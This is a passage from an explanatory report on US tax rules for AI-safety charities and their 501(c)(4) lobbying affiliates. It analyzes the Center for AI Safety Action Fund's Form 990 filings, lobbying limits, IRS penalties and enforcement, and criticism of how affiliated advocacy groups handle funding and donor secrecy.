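Suppose the Senate takes up the testing bill on 1 September, and the pair issues a press release under both logos. The charity's chief scientist says the power grid study shows why "the Senate should pass this bill". The affiliate's president adds, "Call your senators today." The release includes the full study, which the charity has sent to only 50 specialists.

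The scientist's sentence contains no call to action, so on its own it would not be grass roots lobbying by this charity. The joint release is grass roots lobbying because the president's sentence adds a direct call to action to the study. The release may cost only $1,000 in staff time, but if the IRS decided that the charity had prepared the study mainly for lobbying, $120,000 of research costs would count toward its $127,000 limit.

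The pair can fix this by issuing two releases. The charity's release would publish the study widely and quote the scientist, without a call to action. The affiliate would pay for its own release, which would ask people to call their senators. If the pair still wants a joint release, it should distribute the study widely first and record the scientist's time on the release as lobbying. The affiliate could pay the whole cost of the release. Repayment is more useful here than in the website ruling because the lobbying limit applies to what the charity spends.

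If the release praised the bill's sponsor as the only candidate in a close race who takes AI risk seriously, the charity would be supporting a candidate under its own logo, no matter who paid for the release. The charity should remove its name and its scientist from that release, and the affiliate should send it alone.

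## What public filings show about the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

Outsiders can read a pair's tax returns, though not its time sheets or board minutes. Federal law makes nearly all of Form 990 public, apart from most donors' names. The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund are a useful example because Dan Hendrycks leads the charity and is president of the Action Fund, and because two answers on the Action Fund's 2024 return seem to contradict each other.

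### The parts of Form 990 to read

The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) generally don't let organizations with different tax numbers combine their returns, even if a single audit covers both. A reader therefore needs two returns for the same year. The table lists the most useful parts and the Action Fund's answers for 2024, as Siviq reproduces them:

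| Part of the form | What to look for | Action Fund, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part IV, line 3 | Campaign activity | None |
| Part IV, line 34, and Schedule R | Related organizations and dealings with them | None |
| Part VI, line 1 | Voting directors, and how many are independent | Two, one of them independent |
| Part VI, lines 6 and 7 | Whether anyone outside the board appoints directors or approves decisions | No |
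| Part VII | Officers' weekly hours and pay, here and at related organizations | Hendrycks: five hours here, unpaid |
| Part IX | Grants, lobbying fees, legal fees | No grants; $501,237 for lobbying; $476,914 for legal work |
| Part XII | Whether the audit covers this organization alone | Consolidated audit |
| Schedule D | Items in the audited accounts that the return leaves out | $98,798 of donated services or facilities |

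Schedule C (lobbying) and Schedule I (grants) of the charity's return are also important. A social welfare organization leaves the form's main lobbying question blank because the IRS asks it only of charities. The $501,237 therefore covers only what the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists, not the time its own employees spent lobbying.

### Which year the figures describe

Both organizations use the calendar year and have filed near the end of the six-month extension. The IRS received the Action Fund's 2023 return on 15 November 2024, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. The Action Fund signed its 2024 return on 17 November 2025 because the 15th fell on a weekend.

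In June 2026, the latest returns in the databases were those for 2024. The extended deadline for the 2025 returns was 16 November 2026, so both organizations have probably filed them. Cause IQ took eight weeks to post the figures from the 2023 return, and a similar delay would put the 2025 figures online in January 2027. Readers who need them sooner can request copies of the returns from the organizations, which are legally required to provide them.

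Databases also contain errors. Lucido, which compares nonprofit salaries, lists the charity's 2024 expenses as $0, while Impala lists a budget of about $7.2 million for the same year. Strange figures are worth checking against the tax return.

Status labels can be out of date or hard to interpret. In January 2025 Cause IQ listed the Action Fund's California status as "May Not Operate or Solicit for Charitable Purposes". This may mean only that the state had not registered the group as a charity, rather than that it had penalized the group, since the same entry showed no registration number and the category "Mutual Benefit". The California Attorney General's registry has the current status.

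### Revenue and spending

The Action Fund formed in July 2023, so its first return covers about half a year. Intellispect, another database, has the 2023 figures:

| | Action Fund, 2023 | Action Fund, 2024 | Center for AI Safety, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 | $10,235,085 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 | $7,163,607 |
| Assets at year-end | $607,985 | $1,890,527 | About $12.6 million |

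In 2024 the Action Fund spent about a third as much as the charity. It ended the year with $1,887,441 in cash, enough for nine months at that year's rate of spending.

The Action Fund had four employees in 2024, up from two. That number counts everyone who received a wage statement during the year, so fewer may have worked there at any one time. Pay and benefits came to $570,202, about 24% of spending. In November 2026, the Action Fund's web page *Action Fund Team* named only the executive director, Varun Krovi, though such pages often leave out junior staff.

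Most of the Action Fund's spending went to outside firms and consultants. Besides lobbying and legal fees, it spent $765,098 on "other" services, its largest single expense at 32% of the total. Filers are asked to itemize this line when it exceeds 10% of spending, but the supplementary notes that Siviq reproduces cover only governance. The $765,098 could have gone to policy consultants, event organizers or the charity itself, as repayment for shared staff.

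The Action Fund also reported that no contractor received more than $100,000. If that is correct, at least 18 contractors must have shared its $1,743,249 in lobbying, legal and other fees, but the answer may be a mistake. The return doesn't name the lobbying firms, though the Action Fund would have had to name any of the highest-paid ones that received more than $100,000.

The sources of the money are harder to trace. The Action Fund reported $3,532,366 in contributions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,621,000 in 2024, which would be 46% of that total if Jaan Tallinn paid it in full that year.

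Searching funders' returns gives a partial picture of the charity's income. Grantable lists eight grants to the charity in 2024, totaling $2.3 million, or 22% of its revenue. The list can't be complete, because its largest grant is $1,050,540, while Impala reports that the largest that year was over $1.9 million. The same kind of search can also work within a pair, since any grant from the charity to the Action Fund should appear on the charity's return.

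### SB 1047 and the need for a second organization

The Action Fund's main achievement for 2024, according to its tax return, was co-sponsoring California's Senate Bill 1047. In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside group that works with the legislator who introduces it. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

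The Action Fund paid outside lobbyists nothing in 2023 and $501,237 in 2024. Its legal fees rose from $16,415 to $476,914, and it classed $454,641 of the 2024 amount as program work. Drafting and defending a complicated state bill may explain the increase, but the return doesn't describe what the lawyers did. Federal lobbying reports are a second source on the group's activity, but they don't cover state bills.

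The figures bear on whether the Center needed a second organization. If one charity had done the work of both in 2024, it would have spent about $9.56 million. With the 501(h) election, its lobbying limit would have been about $628,000 ($225,000 for the first $1.5 million, plus 5% of the rest).

The outside lobbying fees alone would have been about $127,000 under this limit. Krovi and the senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, together cost $426,255, so the charity would have exceeded the limit if they spent more than 30% of their time lobbying. Even if neither of them lobbied, it would have exceeded the limit if more than about $127,000 of the legal work was preparation for lobbying.

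The second organization was therefore probably necessary in 2024, but by a smaller margin than at Americans for Responsible Innovation. In 2023 the Action Fund's budget was small enough that a charity of the Center's size could have done the work itself. The founders evidently set up the Action Fund before they needed the extra capacity to lobby, which gave them time to hire staff and raise money before SB 1047.

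The Center for AI Safety presents the Action Fund's work as part of its own. The advocacy section of *AISN #45*, the charity's newsletter reviewing 2024, begins with the Action Fund's launch and mentions SB 1047. It dates the launch to 2024, although the Action Fund had existed since July 2023. It is probably referring to the July 2024 event in Washington that formally launched both organizations there. Senator Brian Schatz and Representative French Hill spoke at the event, and more than 100 people attended.

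The Action Fund's return doesn't show whether or how the two organizations shared the cost of a joint event. The Action Fund reported no spending on conferences or travel in 2024. Its share may be part of the $765,098 it reported for other services, or the charity may have paid for the event as part of its own educational work.

### A board of two

The Action Fund had two voting directors in 2024, presumably Krovi and Hendrycks, because both were directors in 2023 and the only other person listed for 2024 is Calvin. Krovi worked full time and received $293,975 in pay and benefits.

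Under the form's rules, a director is independent only if neither the organization nor a related one pays the director as an employee. This rules out Krovi, so the independent director must be Hendrycks. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* lists Hendrycks as the charity's executive and research director, and Lucido puts the executive director's 2024 compensation at $321,000. The Action Fund can still call Hendrycks independent because it doesn't treat the charity as a related organization.

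If the two organizations were related, neither director would count as independent, and the Action Fund would have to report Hendrycks's hours and salary at the charity. It reported zero for both, which is correct if the organizations are unrelated but does not mean that Hendrycks has no other job. The answers about independence, hours and pay on any pair's return depend on line 34, so it is best to read that line first.

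A small board also makes conflicts of interest harder to handle. The Action Fund's policy is that a "disinterested board" approves executives' pay. Krovi can't vote on Krovi's own salary, so Hendrycks would have to decide alone. If the Action Fund signs a cost-sharing agreement with the charity, Hendrycks has the conflict and Krovi would have to decide. The organization had a larger board when it hired Krovi in September 2023, and it reported that it had first compared pay at similar organizations. A third director with no job at either organization would help with both kinds of decision.

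### How the Action Fund can have no related organization

The two organizations share a president and an address. The Action Fund's 2024 return lists its address as 555 Montgomery Street, Suite 1501, in San Francisco, and Benevity's donation page, *Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, gives the same address for the charity. The Action Fund also listed the charity's website, safe.ai, as its own, although it has a separate site. These overlaps do not make the two organizations related on Form 990, because the form defines related organizations by control.

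IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes three situations that matter for a pair:

| Situation that makes two nonprofits related | What is known about the Action Fund in 2024 |
|---|---|
| One has a continuing power to appoint or replace most of the other's directors | The Action Fund reported that nobody outside its board appoints directors |
| Most of one board are directors, officers, employees or agents of the other organization | One of two directors, Hendrycks, works for the charity |
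| The same people form a majority of both boards | Both Action Fund directors would have to sit on the charity's board and form a majority there |

One director out of two is not a majority, so the "No" is consistent with everything known about the board, as long as Krovi was not also an employee or agent of the charity. The power to choose directors must also be "continuing", so the charity would not control the Action Fund if it chose the first directors but had no power to choose later ones.

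The board was closer to the threshold for related organizations the previous year. Intellispect lists four directors at any one time in 2023: Krovi, Hendrycks, Bri Treece and a treasurer, who was replaced that December. Treece was the charity's chief operating officer, so at least half the board came from the charity. If either treasurer also worked there, three of the four directors did, and the two organizations were related. The IRS counts a relationship that exists at any time during the tax year, so even a few weeks would be enough. Comparing the two years would require checking line 34 of the 2023 return and where the treasurers worked.

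### Why the audit was consolidated

The Action Fund reported that in 2024 it was included in a consolidated audit, which presents the accounts of two or more organizations as if they were one, and that it had no separate audit. It did not name the other organization. The charity is the obvious candidate, but if it was the charity, it is unclear how accountants could combine the books of two groups that are not related.

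This may be because tax forms and accounting standards define control differently. Under the Financial Accounting Standards Board's rules for nonprofits, consolidation generally depends on both control and an economic interest. An economic interest exists if, for example, one organization holds significant resources that it must use for the other's purposes, or is responsible for the other's debts.

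| Link between the two organizations | Related on Form 990? | Consolidated accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| One can appoint most of the other's board, and has an economic interest | Yes | Required |
| One controls the other through a contract, and has an economic interest | Not for that reason alone | Allowed |
| Most of one board happen to work for the other organization, which has no right to put them there | Yes | Not for that reason alone |
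| One has an economic interest but no control | No | Not allowed |

Both of the Action Fund's answers would be correct if the second row applies. An affiliation agreement could give the charity enough influence for accountants to consolidate the two organizations' financial statements, even though the charity can't appoint the Action Fund's directors.

There are other innocent explanations. Accountants sometimes prepare "combined" statements for organizations under common management, and Form 990 has no box for these, so a preparer may choose "consolidated" as the nearest match. The preparer may also have ticked the box by mistake.

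On Schedule D, the Action Fund gave its revenue in the audited accounts as $3,675,951. This figure must describe the Action Fund alone, because the two organizations' combined revenue was about $13.8 million. The preparer could have taken it from consolidated accounts, which often include a separate column for each organization. Alternatively, the Action Fund may have had its own audit and checked the "consolidated" box by mistake. The audit report would show which explanation is right.

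None of these explanations involves a breach of tax law. If the Action Fund did answer line 34 incorrectly, that would be a reporting error and would not by itself mean that the charity had paid for anything improper.

### The $98,798 of donated services or facilities

Audited revenue and audited expenses are each $98,798 higher than the figures on the return. Audited accounts include the value of certain donated services and free use of facilities, which Form 990 excludes from both totals. The Action Fund therefore received $98,798 worth of help that it did not pay for, about 4% of its audited expenses. The return does not identify the donor or describe the help.

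A law firm may have worked on SB 1047 without charge. Under accounting rules, organizations record free professional work like this, but not most other volunteer work. The charity may also have provided staff time or office space. The Action Fund reported no occupancy costs in 2023 and $17,540 in 2024. It was therefore paying something for its office by 2024, but there is no way to tell whether it paid its full share.

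Hendrycks's time could be part of the total. At $321,000 for a 2,080-hour year, five hours a week comes to about $40,000 a year. But Hendrycks may have volunteered those hours on his own time, or the Action Fund may have repaid the charity for them.

Suppose the charity provided all $98,798. The help would not count as lobbying if it was a controlled grant for research. If the charity attached no conditions, it would have to count the help toward its 2024 ceilings, which were about $508,000 for all lobbying and $127,000 for grass roots lobbying if it had made the 501(h) election:

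- If the Action Fund did only direct lobbying, the help would use 19% of the overall ceiling.
- If it spent at least $98,798 on grass roots lobbying, the help would use 78% of the grass roots ceiling.

Either amount would be within the limits if the charity did little other lobbying. It would be a problem only if the charity did not count it or had already used up its allowance.

### Schedules C, I and R of the charity's return

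Readers can answer some of these questions from the charity's 2024 return, filed under tax number 88-1751310. They may need the full return, because databases often show only totals and salaries.

| Schedule | What to look for | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| C | Part II-A, which every charity with the 501(h) election completes | Whether the charity made the election, and how much lobbying it counted |
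| I | The Action Fund's tax number, 93-2442608, among the recipients | Whether the charity gave it more than $5,000 |
| R | The Action Fund in Part II, and any dealings in Part V | Whether the charity considers the two related, and what passed between them |

The IRS requires every charity with a 501(h) election to complete Schedule C, even if it didn't lobby. Lucido lists a policy lead at the Center for AI Safety who earned $213,000 in 2024. The center's Schedule C would show whether it counted any of its policy work as lobbying.

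The first check on Schedule R is whether the two organizations' returns agree. If the Center for AI Safety lists the Action Fund as a related organization but the Action Fund lists none, one of the returns is wrong.

If the charity does list the Action Fund, Part V is the most useful page in either return. It covers grants, loans, rent, shared employees, shared mailing lists and repaid expenses. The IRS requires a charity to report the amount for each type of dealing with a related social welfare organization that exceeds $50,000 in a year. The amount is the market value of what either side provided, whichever is higher, so free services count. Because the threshold applies to each type separately, the charity would have to report $98,798 of staff time but could leave out $49,000 of staff time and $49,000 of office space.

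But neither organization has to complete this page if both say they are unrelated. The charity could invoice the Action Fund for shared staff every month, and the payments would appear only as part of "other services" on the Action Fund's return and as part of revenue on the charity's. Two organizations whose boards overlap by exactly half can therefore file accurate returns that show almost nothing about how they divide their costs.

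Schedule I covers cash grants and some donated goods, but not staff time or office space. If the Action Fund isn't listed, that would show only that the charity made no large grant to it.

### Documents to ask for

A donor who wants to know more should start with the audit report. California requires charities with revenue of at least $2 million to have their accounts audited and make them public, and the Center for AI Safety's revenue is well above that. The notes should explain which organizations the accounts cover and why. They normally also describe significant dealings between affiliates, and may identify who donated the $98,798.

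A large donor can also ask to see the cost-sharing agreement before giving. Three questions would cover most of what the returns leave out:

- Who employs the people who work for both organizations?
- How does the Action Fund repay the charity for their time, and how soon?
- Who pays for Hendrycks's five hours a week?

Paired organizations that keep good records should be able to answer all three questions quickly. The donor can then check the answers against the audit report and the 2025 returns.

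## Who enforces the separation and what a breach costs

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces the tax rules that keep a charity separate from its affiliate. It can tax the charity or the people who run it, or revoke the charity's exemption. But it examines very few nonprofits, so a journalist or an opponent's lawyer may be the first to ask hard questions about a pair.

### Penalties for each kind of breach

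Different sections of the tax code cover different breaches:

| Breach | What the charity pays | What individuals pay | When the charity can lose its exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying over the limit, with the 501(h) election (section 4911) | 25% of the excess | Nothing | When lobbying exceeds 150% of its limits over four years |
| Substantial lobbying, without the election (section 4912) | 5% of the year's lobbying costs, if it loses its exemption | Managers who knew the exemption was at risk: 5% | In any year when lobbying is "substantial" |
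| Campaign intervention (section 4955) | 10% of the spending, plus 100% if it doesn't correct it | Managers who knowingly agreed: 2.5%, up to $5,000; those who refuse to correct it: 50%, up to $10,000 | After any amount |
| Overpaying an insider (section 4958) | Nothing | The insider: 25% of the excess, plus 200% if not repaid; managers who knowingly agreed: 10%, up to $20,000 | In serious or repeated cases |
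| Subsidy to the affiliate | Depends on whether it paid for lobbying or campaign work | Same | Same |

Suppose a charity with the 501(h) election pays $40,000 for advertisements that its affiliate runs. If the ads ask people to call their senators about an AI bill, and the charity has room under its grass roots limit, it owes no tax. If it has already reached the limit, it owes $10,000 in tax. If the ads endorse a Senate candidate, the charity owes $4,000, and a manager who knowingly approved the payment owes $1,000. The charity can also lose its tax exemption for the endorsement alone.

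The charity must also correct the campaign spending by recovering what it can and adopting safeguards against a repeat. If it doesn't, it owes another $40,000, and a manager who refuses to agree to the correction owes $10,000. Recovery is easier within a pair because the affiliate can return the $40,000 that was spent. Repayment limits the tax, but the endorsement is still unlawful.

Overpayment is a risk for executives who work for both organizations. Suppose a charity pays its chief executive $300,000 for full-time work, but the executive spends a fifth of that time working for the affiliate, which pays them separately. The charity has paid $60,000 for work it didn't receive. The executive could owe $15,000 in tax, and would have to either return the $60,000 or owe another $120,000.

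A charity can also lose its exemption for giving a substantial private benefit to outsiders, and the American Campaign Academy was denied an exemption on this ground. The section 4958 taxes apply only to benefits for people or organizations with substantial influence over the charity, so they don't cover every such case.

### How a church lost its exemption

Four days before the 1992 presidential election, a church in Binghamton, New York, ran full-page newspaper ads urging Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton. The ads asked for tax-deductible donations to help pay for them. The IRS opened an inquiry three weeks later and revoked the church's tax exemption in January 1995. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the revocation in *Branch Ministries v. Rossotti* (2000).

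The IRS had never before revoked a genuine church's exemption over politics. The church submitted hundreds of pages of news reports about political activity at other churches that had kept their exemptions, but the court rejected its claim of selective prosecution. So a charity can't count on keeping its exemption just because others have done the same thing.

The court thought that losing the exemption would be "more symbolic than substantial" for the church. Churches don't need IRS recognition, so this one could claim 501(c)(3) status again as long as it stayed out of campaigns. An AI safety charity would generally have to reapply, and until it regained its status, donors could not rely on deducting their gifts and foundations would have to supervise their grants much more closely. The charity would probably not owe income tax on the gifts, since the IRS told the court that revocation doesn't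 turn genuine donations into taxable income.

Under the IRS procedure that the D.C. Circuit described, donors to a listed charity can generally keep their deductions if they gave before the IRS announced that it had revoked the charity's exemption and didn't know about the revocation. Past donors are therefore safer than some warnings suggest. For example, the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) says the IRS can revoke an exemption retroactively and could require donors to amend old returns.

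The church also complained that it had no other way to speak about candidates. The court replied that the church could form a 501(c)(4) organization, which could set up a political action committee. The church would have to incorporate the affiliate separately and keep records showing that deductible gifts had not paid for the committee's work. The court described the 501(c)(4) itself as subject to the campaign ban, although the IRS's view is that a 501(c)(4) may do some campaign work. A cautious affiliate can therefore run its campaign work through a committee.

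The decision also strengthens the legal basis for pairs. In *Regan*, only three justices said that the lobbying limit was constitutional because a charity could lobby through an affiliate. The D.C. Circuit noted that, in a 1984 case, the Supreme Court confirmed those three justices' description of *Regan*'s holding.

### When the IRS looks at an affiliate

In Alliance for Justice's *“The Connection” Helps a Nonprofit Coalition Under Attack*, an unnamed nonprofit leader describes an IRS investigation of a group with a charity, a social welfare organization and a state political committee. The IRS called soon after an official of a state political party told a newspaper that the charity was improperly funding its affiliate's partisan work.

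In an anonymous account from the Alliance for Justice, a political opponent's public accusation led to an IRS investigation of a group. The group's leader explained its structure to the IRS agent and lent her the Alliance's legal guide. The IRS concluded that the group was following the law and closed the case with a "no change" letter. The account shows how an investigation can start, but it is weak evidence about how investigations usually end, because it is anonymous and comes from the guide's publisher.

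The published cases show that separate finances and the use of the charity's name both matter. In the 1973 *Shultz* case, the court held that a charity with accounts separate from its sister organization's was entitled to an exemption. In the shared-website ruling, having the charity's name on the endorsements was a violation even though the affiliate had paid its share.

A social welfare organization can also lose its exemption, for example if campaign work becomes its primary activity. *Democratic Leadership Council v. United States* (2008) concerned a political group whose 501(c)(4) exemption the IRS had revoked. Haynes and Ford report in the Journal of Accountancy that the court called the revocation a clear abuse of discretion and ordered a refund. The court said that the group may not have deserved its exemption, but that it had operated much as it told the IRS it would. An affiliate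 that plans campaign work therefore has a good reason to pay for an IRS ruling and describe those plans fully in its application.

### How often the IRS examines nonprofits

The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* reports that the IRS examined 889 returns in the main Form 990 series in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The earlier examination figures in the table are calculated from the yearly percentage changes that Fox Rothschild lists. The revocation figures come from *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

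| Fiscal year | Form 990-series returns examined | Exemptions revoked after an examination | Exemptions revoked for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 1,380 | 94 | 35,868 |
| 2022 | About 1,340 | 53 | 57,922 |
| 2023 | About 1,030 | 141 | 59,378 |
| 2024 | About 670 | 87 | 66,267 |
| 2025 | 889 | 44 | 56,932 |

Exempt organizations filed about 1.5 million annual returns and notices in 2025, and the IRS examined roughly one for every 1,700 filed. The chance of examination is probably higher for an organization the size of the Center for AI Safety, because the total includes brief electronic notices from very small groups. The figures don't show how many examinations concerned lobbying, campaigns or affiliates.

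An organization is far more likely to lose its exemption for failing to file for three years in a row than for breaching the separation. Revocation after the third missed year is automatic. A pair has two returns to file each year, and a dormant affiliate's return is easy to forget.

Observers disagree about why examinations rose by a third in 2025. In *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the IRS*, Young (2026) sees the rise as proof that the agency is following the administration's directives. Fox Rothschild, where Young is a partner, reads the administration's public statements as suggesting a focus on left-leaning groups and those formed by its political adversaries. If that reading is right, AI safety groups that oppose the administration's AI policy have reason to worry.

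TIGTA gives a simpler explanation, that the IRS had hired more staff to examine exempt organizations. This fits the longer trend better, since examinations fell while the agency was short of staff and in 2025 were still below their 2023 level. But it doesn't rule out political selection, because the totals don't show which groups the IRS chose. The increase may not last, because the IRS division that oversees exempt organizations, retirement plans and government bodies lost 723 employees, about 32% of its workforce, between January 2025 and January 2026.

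In an audit, the agency may ask for board minutes, contracts with insiders, bank statements, websites and lobbying contracts. Young says it checks whether these records agree with each other and with the Form 990. A pair should therefore compare its two organizations' records before any audit. If the charity's invoices show 450 hours of lobbying for the affiliate, for example, the affiliate's accounts should show payment for 450 hours.

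IRS officials also want whistleblowers to help them get exempt groups to comply, according to *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny* (Cohn, 2026). In a paired organization, a former employee who had to falsify time sheets would be an obvious whistleblower.

### State officials, Congress and the press

State attorneys general enforce the law on charitable assets, so they can act even when the IRS does not. The District of Columbia's case against the National Rifle Association's charity led to governance reforms without affecting the charity's federal tax exemption. A state can also act against an organization that misleads donors about where their gifts will go.

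Congress can't revoke a group's exemption through an investigation, but its committees can demand documents, hold hearings and propose new laws. In 2023, the House tax committee raised concerns about affiliated nonprofits across the nonprofit sector, without singling out AI safety groups.

No formal complaint or government inquiry about the legal structure of an AI safety pair appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists, because people can complain to the IRS privately and tax law keeps examinations confidential.

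In a September 2026 Washington Examiner investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of the AI company Anthropic back organizations that warn about AI's possible harms. The criticism concerns the organizations' funding and independence, but backing from a company's allies is not in itself a breach of tax law.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

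Parties to a lawsuit can sometimes demand information that doesn't appear in a nonprofit's public tax return. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it. They included Encode, which supported California's AI safety bill SB 53, and The Midas Project.

Recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas said the company wanted private communications about the bill and information about their contacts and funders, especially Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. They called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence and uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case.

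*OpenAI's Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*, a Particle News summary of other outlets' reporting, counts at least seven subpoena recipients. Six had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. Encode and The Midas Project were among those that denied receiving money from Musk. Some recipients said insurers had since refused to cover them.

It is unclear what documents, if any, OpenAI obtained, and nothing public indicates that the subpoenas revealed hidden control of any of the groups. A recipient can object to a subpoena and ask a judge to narrow it, but that takes lawyers. A pair should therefore assume that an opponent may someday read its grant agreements and emails about which organization should do what.

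### Criticism of affiliated groups

One of critics' two main complaints about affiliated groups is that a few people and funders can look like many independent voices. Brad Carson, for example, has a leading role in Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), its charity and Public First Action, so a legislator who hears from all three is hearing from connected groups. But shared leaders or funders don't prove that the groups take orders from one another, and several organizations can reach the same view independently.

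The other complaint is that social welfare organizations hide their donors. Transformer criticizes mainly groups that give money to super PACs, which would have to name the donors if they gave directly. Its criticism applies less to ordinary issue advocacy, such as educational events and polling, so a pair that does research and lobbying but stays out of elections largely avoids it.

One reply is that groups on the other side also use 501(c)(4)s that keep their donors private, including Build American AI, which favors industry-friendly federal rules, and Innovation Council Action, which supports the administration's approach to AI. This only partly defends Public First Action, because when Transformer compared the three groups, Public First Action was the only one sending money to super PACs. Public First Action's main opponent, the super PAC Leading the Future, named all its own donors,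 although it also funded Build American AI.

The other reply is that the law allows these arrangements. That is correct, and in both *Regan* and *Branch Ministries* the courts pointed to an affiliate as the lawful way to do what a charity can't. It answers a charge of illegality but not one of secrecy:

| Practice | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| Two organizations share a name and leaders | Yes, if they keep separate accounts and the affiliate pays its share of costs |
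| One donor funds several groups that make the same argument | Yes |
| A social welfare organization keeps its donors' names private | Yes, unless state or election law requires disclosure |
| It gives money from unnamed donors to a super PAC | Usually, if campaign work stays secondary and no donor uses it to contribute under another name |
| A charity pays for its affiliate's lobbying | Yes, within the charity's own lobbying limit |
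| A charity pays for its affiliate's endorsements | No |
| Either organization lies to donors about how it will use their gifts | No |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger disclosure rules for election spending. It estimates that before the 2026 midterms, AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. It counts Anthropic, which supports AI safeguards, among these developers, so it treats Anthropic's money as part of the same problem.

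A pair can answer much of the criticism without waiting for new rules. Each organization can name the other on its website and in its reports, as ARI's charity does on its site, and can publish a list of its large donors. Naming the affiliate has almost no downside. The social welfare organization may lose some gifts if it publishes donors' names, because privacy is one reason people give to it.
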